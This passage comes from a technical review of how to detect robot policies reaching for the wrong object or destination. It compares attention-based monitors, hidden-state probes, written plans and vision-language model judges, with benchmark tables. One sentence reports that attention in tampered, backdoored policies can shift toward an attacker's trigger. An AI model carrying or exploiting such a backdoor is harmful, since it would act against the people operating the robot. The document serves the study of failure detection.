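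A new type of task needs at least one successful rollout as a reference, and more to set the limits. The researchers also tried a version of the calibration that does carry a guarantee, using a third of the successful rollouts for the averages and standard deviations and the rest for q. Average detection fell to 76% with OpenVLA-OFT and 84% with UniVLA, and varied widely depending on how they divided the rollouts.

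### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Language-model researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains what a network does. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in text models often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero and often got the same result, though they found that the words with the largest weights usually had more influence than those with the smallest.

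Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They called attention "an explanation, not the explanation". According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), their main objection was that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the ones the model had learned. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that no theory settles the matter.

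If attention reliably differs between correct and wrong reaches, a monitor can use the difference to detect wrong reaches, whether or not attention causes them. But if the arm can change direction while attention stays the same, the monitor will miss some errors.

Experiments on robots show that attention to the image affects behaviour. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented the action-producing part of π0.5 from attending to the camera images. Its success rates on four LIBERO task sets fell from 93.5–99.5% to 0–4%. In *DTP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed only the image patches that drew strong attention but seemed irrelevant to the instruction. One policy's success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 29.2% to 37.5%, and another's from 6.2% to 11.5%. Gains on a different simulated robot were only one to three percentage points.

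### Attention on the right object, arm at the wrong place

A monitor can read attention to the image from the words of the instruction or from the action. Attention from the word "butter" shows where the network locates the butter, while attention from the action shows which parts of the image the network uses to produce the movement.

The attention from an object's name can mislead a monitor. Zhang and colleagues measured this attention in π0.5 using a scene from training, but requested a different object than in training. The requested object received 4.5 times as much attention from its name as the average part of the image, yet the gripper almost never closed on it.

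Attention from the action is more relevant, but their experiments show that it too can stay nearly the same while the number of correct reaches changes a lot. π0.5 reached the moved object more than twice as often when they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, but the action's attention to that object at the start of the rollout rose by only 4% in the median rollout. Blocking the route through the image instead eliminated correct reaches, and this attention fell by 46%.

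They measured ordinary attention at the first query, whereas OGAM weights attention by its influence and follows it over time, so OGAM might detect some of these differences. Even so, attention might become informative only once the arm is near the wrong cup, because the action's attention to an object was weak when the gripper was far away and grew as it approached, especially in the wrist camera's image.

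Attention often follows the robot's current activity. When Shi and colleagues instructed a policy to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, the policy's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. But when they replaced an object's name in an instruction, the policy often continued with the original task.

Something similar happens when the user changes the instruction partway through a task. *DeRail* (2026) tested this by changing the instruction after the robot had worked on one task for 24 steps. Attention in the main camera's image shifted 46.1% less than when the same change was made at the start, and it often stayed on the previous target. If the arm also keeps moving toward the old target, a monitor can use attention to detect that the policy has not followed the new instruction.

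The choice of layer also matters. *STAR* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the task's objects declines in the later layers of the VLAs it examined. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in policies an attacker has tampered with, attention in deep layers can move from the task's objects to the attacker's trigger.

### A single head as a target indicator

A monitor can read a single attention head whose attention tends to fall on the target, instead of combining many heads. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a head in π0.5. They ran four simulated rollouts and measured how much attention each head gave to the object the robot was supposed to approach, or to the destination once the robot was carrying the object. They chose the head with the highest score, which was in layer 12.

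The program adds up the head's attention to each object over several recent steps, then divides by the object's area in the image to get a density. This keeps it from favoring large objects just because they cover more patches. If a bowl gets 0.2 of the attention and covers 100 pixels, its density is 0.002. If a stove gets 0.3 and covers 400 pixels, its density is 0.00075, so the bowl is the likely target. If the two highest densities are too close, the program doesn't pick a target. Reading the head's attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but finding and tracking the objects takes longer.

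Park and colleagues use the result to prevent collisions. Their program lets the gripper approach the likely target and treats everything else as an obstacle. A wrong-target monitor could compare this likely target with the instruction, but they did not test this.

One test used 80 rollouts of long tasks, 36 of which failed, to check whether the head's attention predicts failure. Attention density on the current target, measured early in the rollout, separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC was 0.70 when density was measured over the whole rollout. Density on the destination, which the robot did not yet need, gave an AUROC of 0.55, so the result does not simply reflect how focused the attention was.

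It is still unclear whether this head marks the object the user requested or the one the arm is approaching, because the two are the same in a normal rollout. Telling them apart would require rollouts in which the robot confidently reaches for the wrong object. If the head still marked the requested object in those rollouts, it would have the same weakness as attention from the object's name.

### Attention heads that detect a lost robot

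Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, applied a similar idea to mobile robots that follow written directions. Their policy, NaVILA, has 1,024 attention heads. They looked for heads whose attention moved through the instruction as the robot moved along its route, for example from "leave the kitchen" to "turn left at the sofa". They then selected the three of these whose focus changed most when the robot went off course.

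The monitor measures the entropy of these heads' attention, which is how widely they spread it over the words of the instruction. Entropy is 0 when all the attention is on one word and 1 when every word gets the same amount. The monitor divides the current entropy by its average over the previous ten steps and raises an alarm if the ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. The alarm can therefore go off when attention simply fails to become more focused, even if it doesn't become more scattered.

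In buildings the policy had seen in training, the attention monitor caught 44.6% of deviations with a false-alarm rate of 11.7%. In new buildings, it caught 41.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. A simple rule that raises an alarm when the robot stops making progress caught 24.5% in the familiar buildings and 29.6% in the new ones, but with about half as many false alarms. The monitor's balanced accuracy was about 66% in both settings, compared with 60% and 62% for the rule.

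The nine-step wait reduces false alarms but uses up much of the available time. In rollouts that started correctly and then went off course, the median deviation lasted only nine or ten steps.

This monitor is also less suited than OGAM to detecting wrong targets, because it measures how focused the attention is, not whether it falls on the right target. A robot heading for the wrong door could keep its attention focused, and the monitor would then raise no alarm.

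## Do the policy's hidden states or stated reasoning reveal a wrong target?

Hidden states can reveal that a rollout is failing, sometimes before the mistake happens, but there is little direct evidence that they reveal a wrong target. The studies of four monitors that use hidden states, SAFE, VLA-TuG, Progress Probes and MIND, report no detection rate for wrong-target failures alone. Some policies write out a plan before they move, and a monitor can check the target named in the plan, but the robot doesn't always act on that object.

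### How a probe works

At each query, a VLA turns the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These are its hidden states, or activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the rollout will fail. The simplest kind is linear. If z is the list of activations, the prediction is

w · z + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The policy has to compute z anyway, so a probe adds very little delay.

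Unlike an action monitor, a probe has indirect access to the instruction, because the instruction affects the hidden states. Whether the probe uses that information depends on its training.

### Learning from successes and failures

*SAFE*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trains one probe for many tasks. It takes the hidden state eₜ from the policy's last layer at each query, and a small network g turns it into a number between 0 and 1. In the simpler of its two versions, the score is the running total of these numbers:

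sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the scores of failed rollouts and lowers those of successful ones. Each rollout needs only one label, success or failure, which applies to all its steps.

A running total tends to be higher for longer rollouts, so the researchers compared all LIBERO rollouts of a task at the step where the shortest one ended. On tasks outside the probe's training data, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across four simulated settings and averaged 0.78. The best alternative, which measured how close the hidden state was to stored failures and successes, averaged 0.74.

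On a real robot with 13 tasks, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. *SAFE* suggests that the real failures were too varied to share a pattern. Failures in simulation were more uniform. π0-FAST mostly failed through unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view, and OpenVLA often froze or shook. Nothing suggests that a smooth grasp of the blue cup would produce hidden states like the ones in these failures.

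### Training on the steps before the failure

The hidden states may show what a failed rollout looks like once a bowl has fallen on the floor, but a monitor should detect the problem sooner. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, VLA-TuG, to do this. From each failed rollout, they therefore used only the steps up to the failure and labeled all of them as failing.

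At each query, VLA-TuG separately averages the hidden states for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into one list of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries information from one query to the next, takes these lists as input. Its outputs include a failure score and the kind of failure, or failure mode.

The ten failure modes include a wrong object and a wrong destination. Gemini 3.5 Flash assigned the modes and failure times from videos, so the labels depend on how well that model recognises a wrong object. The table shows the distribution of modes for GR00T on LIBERO-X, a harder version of LIBERO.

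| Failure mode | Share of failures | Average time of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or control | 37.0% | 5.8 s |
| Right object, wrong destination | 12.3% | 14.3 s |
| Stuck, looping or frozen | 14.1% | 15.5 s |
| Object knocked over, pushed away or dropped | 10.8% | 15.1 s |
| Right destination, wrong final position | 9.9% | 21.9 s |
| No secure grasp of the right object | 9.0% | 12.0 s |
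| Container not opened or closed as required | 4.7% | 18.7 s |
| Button or knob pressed without effect | 1.5% | 26.8 s |
| Too slow, without a clear mistake | 0.2% | 60.0 s |
| Other | 0.4% | 8.6 s |

Nearly half of these LIBERO-X failures are wrong-target failures, so the results are the closest available evidence on how well probes detect them. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They plot this early detection rate against the false-alarm rate, up to 40% false alarms, and report the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum possible area. A monitor whose early detection rate always equalled its false-alarm rate would score 20.

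| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | STAC | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, new rollouts | 67.9 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 21.0 | 12.6 |
| New tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| New combinations of skill, object and place | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 28.7 | 13.9 |
| New skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The three probes did much better than the two action monitors on familiar tasks. This fits the argument that action monitors miss wrong-target failures, since the data contained so many of them. On another set of simulated tasks, where 13.6% of π0.5's failures involved a wrong destination and none involved a wrong object, STAC scored 33.8 and ActProbe 39.3 on familiar tasks. But the policy and tasks also differed between the two sets, and wrong-object failures on LIBERO-X happened early, which left an action monitor little time to raise an alarm.

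The probes may also perform well partly because they recognise difficult tasks. VLA-TuG learns to give a high score from the first step of a failed rollout, before the robot has done anything wrong. If GR00T usually fails when asked for the largest bowl, the probe could learn to raise an alarm whenever it encounters that task. The alarm would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the robot is reaching for the wrong bowl. A comparison with each task's past failure rate could separate the two effects, but Podolinsky and colleagues do not report one.

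In a real-robot test on unseen tasks, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM scored 25.1, both only a little above 20. Only 1.2% of the failures involved a wrong object and none involved a wrong destination, so this test provides almost no evidence about wrong targets.

### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

Ordinary conformal calibration limits only false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test to set a threshold h that also guarantees a minimum early detection rate. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and β the lowest acceptable early detection rate, the method aims for

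P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ = 0.1 in their experiments.

The method tests each candidate threshold on past successes and failures. Suppose a threshold raises no alarms in 60 successful rollouts. If its true false-alarm rate were 10%, the chance of this would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so the true rate is probably lower. The method applies the same reasoning to missed failures and accepts a threshold only if it passes both tests. If none passes, it returns no threshold, so the operator learns that the monitor cannot meet the requirements.

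With α at 20%, the monitor could guarantee an early detection rate of 35% in seven of 14 runs on LIBERO-X. In those runs, it caught 58.1% of failures early on familiar tasks, with 10.4% false alarms. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee does not apply, it caught 37.0% early, with 15.5% false alarms. No run could guarantee a false-alarm rate of 10% together with even the lowest early detection rate tested, 10%.

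The two limits also give a minimum probability that an alarm is correct. If a fraction π of rollouts fail, that probability is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

On LIBERO-X, GR00T failed in about 58% of rollouts, so limits of α = 20% and β = 35% guarantee 71%. If the robot failed in only 10% of rollouts, the same limits would guarantee 16%.

The guarantee covers all failures together, so it could hold even if the monitor caught no wrong objects or destinations.

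### Can the probe name a wrong object?

Podolinsky and colleagues report VLA-TuG's accuracy only as an average over all failure modes, so its accuracy at identifying wrong-object failures is unknown. They merged the rarest modes, leaving seven on LIBERO-X. Judging by the published share of each mode, wrong objects and wrong destinations remained separate modes.

At the first alarm, the probe identified the correct mode in 25.5% of cases on new tasks and 20.3% on new skills, averaged so that each of the seven modes counts equally. Guessing would give 14.3%. The correct mode was among the probe's top three in 56% to 60% of cases on unseen tasks, compared with 43% for guessing. The 25.5% average doesn't show the probe's accuracy for wrong objects, which could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

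In one encouraging example, a simulated robot had to put the largest bowl in the left compartment of a bowl drainer but was heading for the right compartment. The probe raised an alarm before the robot released the bowl. A program then moved the gripper to the left, and the policy completed the task. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a demonstration and did not measure how often it works.

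### Comparing progress with the clock

Failures are hard to collect, and a probe trained on one kind may miss another. The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which estimates how much of the task remains, needs only successful demonstrations for training. In a demonstration of length T, the label at time t is 1 − t/T, so no one has to label the data by hand.

In simulation, the probe did about as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.900 for whole rollouts. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 19% of failures by the middle of the episode and 64% by the end. SAFE-LSTM, which also learned from failures, caught 37% and 72%. On a real robot, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.78 for single moments, but only 0.26 on a coffee-bean pouring task, where failures were small and hard to see.

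The score depends partly on elapsed time. If successful rollouts last 20 seconds on average, the expected remaining fraction after 30 seconds is 1 − 30/20 = −0.5. Even if the probe estimates that nothing remains, the score is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, so the monitor may raise an alarm only because the rollout is long. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare their monitor with a timer.

This design is also poorly suited to detecting when a robot confidently acts on the wrong target. A robot that lifts the blue cup at the usual speed may appear to make normal progress until it has finished the wrong task. A stalled arm can also mislead the progress estimate. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that freezing an arm during a reach shifted the task stage that a probe decoded from the policy toward the grasp. The suggested reason is that in demonstrations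 the arm usually stops just before the gripper closes.

### Reading named concepts

A single failure score doesn't explain what went wrong. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, address this with MIND, which breaks the hidden state into parts that have names. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

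x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ.

Almost all the numbers αᵢ are zero. For OpenVLA, m is 16,384, but only about 50 of the αᵢ are nonzero for a typical vector. Each direction uᵢ is a feature, and a program names it by checking when it is active. For example, a feature is named "gripper closing next" if the gripper is about to close at least 90% of the times the feature is active. Each name must also hold on new rollouts.

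The monitor tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. It raises an alarm when this pattern differs from the pattern in successful rollouts, and lists the features that contributed most. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early.

On four simulated tasks with π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. The same kind of monitor using the full hidden state caught 95% with 6% false alarms, although their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.991 and 0.988). MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 158 for a rule based on rollout length, so MIND was not merely acting as a timer. On a real robot, the standard version's AUROCs were only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, and neither was clearly better than guessing.

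MIND is worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the list of concepts and identified the correct failure type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to missing concepts, since a simple rule applied to the same list did no better.

To reliably detect when a robot is grasping the wrong cup, the monitor would need separate features for grasping the red cup and grasping the blue one, and would have to compare them with the instruction. Some of MIND's features indicate which object is in a given part of the image, but its alarm compares activity with past successes, not with the instruction. The π0.5 failures also came from moving and rotating the objects.

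### What a probe can and cannot reveal

Suppose the user asks for the red cup and the robot reaches for the blue one. What a probe could find depends on where the error arose.

| Cause of the error | Target in the hidden state | Position the policy assigns to it | Comparison that reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm follows a memorised movement | Red cup | Where the red cup is | Target's position against the movement |
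| The policy performs another trained task | Blue cup | Where the blue cup is | Target against the instruction |
| The policy mistakes the blue cup for the red one | Red cup | Where the blue cup is | None inside the policy |

π0.5 has made errors that fit each cause. Its arm went to memorised places in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and it switched to other trained tasks in those by Chen, Hou and colleagues. Its confusion of eggplants with grapes in the *APT* trials looks like a recognition error, which only a separate detector could catch.

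To detect the memorised movement, a monitor would need the position that the policy assigns to the red cup. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a probe that predicts the 3D positions of the relevant objects from a VLA's hidden states. A monitor could put these positions into the detour formula for inferring a target from the arm's path. If the policy locates the red cup on the right but the arm moves steadily left, the mismatch is a warning. *ProbeAct* instead detects failed grasps, transports and placements from the gripper's signals and the hand's motion, so it provides no evidence on how well the mismatch would work as a warning.

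To detect a switch to another task, a monitor has to read the goal itself. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the vision-language part of a VLA selects the goal and the action part produces the movement. A probe on π0.5 identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the vision-language part and 62.6% from the action part. If the 76.4% accuracy also held in successful rollouts, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the probe's output didn't match the instruction would raise false alarms in those rollouts about a quarter of the time.

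High accuracy also would not establish what a probe is measuring. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* distinguishes a policy's estimate of its current state from its representation of the action it is about to take. A probe can read both equally well, but editing them has different effects. When researchers edit the policy's estimate of the wrist angle, the arm compensates by moving in the opposite direction to the edit, whereas it follows an edit to the action representation.

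Ahmed and colleagues found that fixing one named feature at a high value in OpenVLA made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, however, they found that the feature for moving in one direction reduced movement that way from 36% of steps to 6%. A monitor can still use such a feature if it predicts the movement. But as with the single attention head in π0.5, a feature that predicts the target in normal rollouts may not predict it when the robot reaches for the wrong object.

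### Written reasoning as a declared target

Some VLAs write a short plan before each action chunk. One of them, DeepThinkVLA, responded to the instruction to turn on a stove by noting that the stove was at the right and that the robot had to turn its knob. A monitor could use such a plan in two steps:

1. Before the arm moves, it compares the object in the plan with the object in the instruction.
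2. During the movement, it uses object tracking to check whether the gripper is approaching the object in the plan.

The plan could be most useful when the instruction describes the target indirectly. If the user asks for the second largest toy and the plan names the toy car on the left, a separate model can check that choice before the arm moves. If the plan only repeats "red cup" from the instruction, it automatically passes a check against the instruction, and checking the movement against the plan adds nothing to checking it directly against the instruction.

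Both checks are informative only if the plan affects what the robot does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing object names in DeepThinkVLA's instructions, its plans or both. They ran 600 rollouts per condition across the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

| Instruction | Plan | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.3% |
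| Original | Objects replaced | 76.5% |
| Objects replaced | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects replaced | Original | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, which share the same altered instruction, restoring the original plan raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. There is much less evidence about which object the robot handles. Trinh and colleagues inspected five rollouts in which only the plan was wrong. Three succeeded, and in the two failures the robot acted on the object in the altered plan.

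The second row is a problem for the first check. When the plan named the wrong objects, the robot still did what the user had asked in 76.5% of rollouts, so an alarm based on the plan would usually have been false. This may overstate the problem, because many of the substituted objects were not in the scene and the robot could not have gone to them. The policy's own planning mistakes might also affect its actions more than edits to the plan do.

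The plan's influence depends on the task and the policy. Altering the plan reduced success by about 20 points on LIBERO-Goal, where only the language identifies the task, but by 3 to 6 points on the other three LIBERO sets, where the scene provides more information. Trinh and colleagues also cite a test of another policy, GraspVLA, with plans that did not match the instruction. GraspVLA completed the planned task in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed one. For a policy like that, a wrong object in the plan would be a strong warning.

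A person can also correct a written plan. In earlier work that Trinh and colleagues describe, rewriting a robot's plan once per rollout using human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

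## Can a vision-language model tell that the robot has the wrong object?

A VLM can often tell that a robot has taken the wrong object, at least when the objects look different and the camera shows them clearly. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 on images from 157 simulated rollouts in which the robot touched or grasped the wrong object. The model classified 147 of them as failures. There is less evidence that VLMs detect a wrong destination. Most tests combine wrong targets with other failures.

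### What the model receives and returns

A VLM used as a monitor receives camera frames, the instruction and a question. It returns a yes-or-no answer, a category or a score. It doesn't need access to the policy's network, so the same VLM can monitor different robots.

RoboJev, an open model described by Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, is a simple example. It receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. The prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt. Instead of writing an explanation, the model computes how strongly it favours "true" over "false" as its next word. If z_true and z_false are its raw scores for the two words, then, apart from a negligible correction,

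P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false) / T)).

T is a constant, here 0.9, that Chen fitted so that the probabilities match how often robots succeed. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability of success is 0.90.

RoboJev counts a wrong task, a dropped object and an unfinished attempt all as failures, so a success probability of 0.1 doesn't show whether the robot lifted the blue cup instead of the red one or dropped the red one.

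### Asking about the object or about success

Suppose the user asks for the red cup. A monitor could ask the VLM, "Did the robot lift the red cup?" To answer, the VLM has to find the red cup, check whether the gripper is holding it and decide whether the lift is complete. An error in any of these steps can make the answer wrong. Naming the red cup in the question may also bias the VLM towards seeing it in the gripper.

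The monitor could instead prompt the VLM with "What is the gripper holding?" A program can then compare the answer, such as "a blue cup", with the instruction. This works as soon as the gripper closes, when the correct answer to "Did it succeed?" is still no in every rollout. But naming the object isn't enough if the instruction is to lift the second largest toy, or if there are three identical cups. To detect a wrong destination, the monitor has to prompt the VLM for the object's location.

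Guru and colleagues combined the two questions in one prompt. They gave the VLM an image showing the target in a red box and an enlarged view of it, followed by eight images of the rollout. They instructed the model to examine what the gripper was holding, compare it with the target and choose one of five outcomes. The researchers had themselves labelled 611 rollouts from three policies. The table shows how Gemini 3.1 classified these rollouts, but omits its other answers.

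| What happened | Rollouts | Classified as success | Classified as wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 | 10 | 126 |
| Touched no object | 177 | 22 | 59 |
| Tried for the right object but hit another one | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| Touched the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 74 | 49 |
| Succeeded | 92 | 77 | 8 |

A monitor that raised an alarm on any answer other than success would catch 94% of the wrong-object rollouts, with false alarms on 16% of the successes. One that raised an alarm only when the answer was "wrong object" would catch 80%, with false alarms on 9%.

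The choice of which answers raise an alarm matters much more for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robotics. It recognised only 12 of the 92 successes and classified most of the others as failed grasps. Raising an alarm on every answer except success would catch 156 of the 157 wrong-object rollouts, but it would also cause false alarms on 87% of the successes. The model's "wrong object" answer was still useful, since raising an alarm only on that answer would catch 66% of the wrong-object rollouts, with false alarms on 10% of the successes.

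Gemini 3.1 was less reliable at diagnosing failures. It answered "wrong object" for 257 rollouts, of which 249 had failed but only 126 involved a wrong object. It chose the correct category for about half of all rollouts, and letting it reason longer did not improve this.

The red box also made the task easier, because the VLM didn't have to work out which object the instruction meant. The experiment doesn't show which question works better on its own, because one prompt asked both.

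### Training on videos with the wrong instruction

Researchers can train a VLM specifically to detect wrong targets, but they need many examples of such failures. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) made these examples from successful demonstrations by keeping each video and replacing its instruction with another of the same type. For example, a video of a robot lifting the red block might get the instruction "lift the blue block", and a video of a block turning right might get one to turn it left.

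They applied this to CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks, and made about half of the examples mismatched. The robot moves competently in both the matched and mismatched examples, so a model has to compare the video with the instruction to tell them apart.

I-FailSense combines several frames into one image and gives it to PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. Training has two stages:

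1. The researchers fine-tune the VLM to answer "success" or "fail". They train small additional matrices in its language part, a method called LoRA, along with the layer that connects the image and language parts.
2. They freeze the VLM and attach three small classifiers, or heads, at different depths of its language part. Each head learns to predict success or failure from the hidden states at its layer.

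The VLM's own answer then counts for two votes and each head's for one. If v is the VLM's answer and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the heads' answers, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the final answer is success when

2v + h₁ + h₂ + h₃ > 2.5.

The VLM's answer therefore stands unless all three heads contradict it. Adding the heads raised accuracy in simulation from 85.7% to 90.6%.

Grislain and colleagues also made a real-robot test from DROID, a collection of demonstrations recorded in many places. They trained the heads on about 6,000 real examples and tested on 276. The table shows results with one camera in simulation and two on real robots, the settings that worked better for I-FailSense. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

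| Test and model | Accuracy | Mismatches caught | False alarms on matching videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, I-FailSense | 90.6% | 87% | 6% |
| Simulation, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 68.0% | 41% | 8% |
| Simulation, GPT-4o | 57.6% | 94% | 75% |
| Real robots, I-FailSense | 74.3% | 79% | 30% |
| Real robots, Qwen2.5-VL | 75.4% | 91% | 40% |
| Real robots, GPT-4o | 58.0% | 95% | 79% |

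In simulation, I-FailSense was much better than the general models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, both now old. On real robots, it only matched Qwen2.5-VL, which had no training for this task. When its heads were trained without real-robot examples, I-FailSense's accuracy on real robots was 62%. GPT-4o caught nearly every mismatch because it rejected most videos, including correct ones.

Relabelled videos also differ from real wrong-target failures. A demonstration shows the robot going cleanly to one goal and finishing, whereas in a real failure it might hesitate between two cups, brush against the wrong one or stop halfway. In the real-robot test, some replacement instructions may name objects that aren't in the scene, which would make the mismatch easy to spot.

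Earlier training data had few examples of wrong targets of any kind. *AHA* (2024) describes a VLM that explains robot failures in free text. Its training data came from FailGen, a program that produces seven types of failure in simulation: an incomplete grasp, a weak grip, a misplaced movement, a wrong rotation, a missing rotation, a wrong order of actions and a wrong target object. None covers taking the right object to the wrong destination. *AHA* acknowledges that the model's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data.

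Grislain and colleagues recreated 400 of these failures, about 15% of which involved a wrong object. I-FailSense caught 89%, compared with 70% for the larger version of AHA. But the test contained no successful attempts, so a model that always answered "fail" would have scored 100%.

### Performance on unfamiliar robots and scenes

The largest independent test of these models had much less favourable results. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 VLM-based detectors on them. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or constructed. Each detector saw a record of a whole attempt and judged whether it had succeeded.

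The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. Each also scored below the model it was fine-tuned from, although two of the differences were negligible.

The table shows the mean over the 13 sources that contained both successes and failures. It also shows two of those sources separately. In one, the failures were wrong objects and wrong placements, and the other has assembly tasks that depend on precise contact.

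| Detector | Mean | Wrong objects and placements | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| I-FailSense | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

On average, I-FailSense did no better than guessing. It did best on the source with wrong objects and placements, as expected from its training, but that source has only 100 attempts.

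Guardian, a VLM fine-tuned on robot failures, scored highest on that source, while its base model scored only 0.56. *Guardian* (2025) describes how the model checks plans and their execution separately. However, Guardian's developers had created that source and one other. On the remaining 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its base model 0.64. Training on a particular kind of wrong target can evidently help a lot with similar videos, but the benefit didn't carry over to other robots and tasks.

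Chen's tests of RoboJev show the same pattern with late-2026 models. RoboJev's training data included videos with mismatched instructions. Chen tested the models on new recordings of the SO-101, a robot arm in the training data, and on recordings from laboratories and robots not in that data. RoboJev and its base model received ten frames from the main camera, and the other models received four.

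| Model | Balanced accuracy, familiar robot | Balanced accuracy, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The fine-tuning improved results in the 268 test attempts on the familiar robot, but not in the 459 in unfamiliar settings. Chen doesn't report wrong-target failures separately, so RoboJev's 95.2% doesn't measure how well it recognises them.

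### Are wrong targets easier or harder than other failures?

Wrong objects are probably among the easier failures for a VLM to detect. In FailBench, detectors did very well when the outcome could be judged from an object's visible motion, but were close to chance when the outcome depended on physical contact. If the robot was asked for a different cup, an image that clearly shows a blue cup in the gripper is enough to identify the error, whereas a gap of a few millimetres between a finger and a cup may be invisible.

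Navasardyan and colleagues inspected some of the errors by hand, mostly those of Gemma 4. Their impression was that the detectors mostly caught cases where the robot acted on the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, and mostly missed slipping grasps, grippers that closed on nothing and objects released in the wrong place. They did not count these cases.

The Gemini 3.1 results support this impression for wrong objects. The model classified 6% of wrong-object rollouts as successes, compared with 47% of failed grasps of the right object.

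The FailBench scores alone are not enough to tell whether a vision-language model can detect a wrong object. The source with wrong targets contains 25 attempts with a wrong object, 25 with a wrong placement or object state, and 50 successes, but Navasardyan and colleagues report one score for all 100. Each attempt also has only a start and an end frame, and the failures come from edited demonstrations.

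The models tended to assume success when images were ambiguous. In one attempt, grapes appeared inside the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras clearly showed them still on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. In another attempt, it reported an apple in an empty bowl. A similar error could make the VLM report that the requested red cup is in the gripper when it isn't. More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this, since Gemma 4's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its correct ones.

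Showing the VLM a smaller part of the image sometimes helps. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the region that would decide the outcome, then judge only that region. This raised its mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, but on the source with wrong objects and placements, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.74. Only 14 answers changed on that source, so the drop could be chance, but cropping could also remove the red cup that the robot should have taken.

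Wrong destinations seem harder to detect than wrong objects. In one example from *Guardian*, the model recognised that a pot had moved to the burner on the right but missed that it was above the burner instead of below it.

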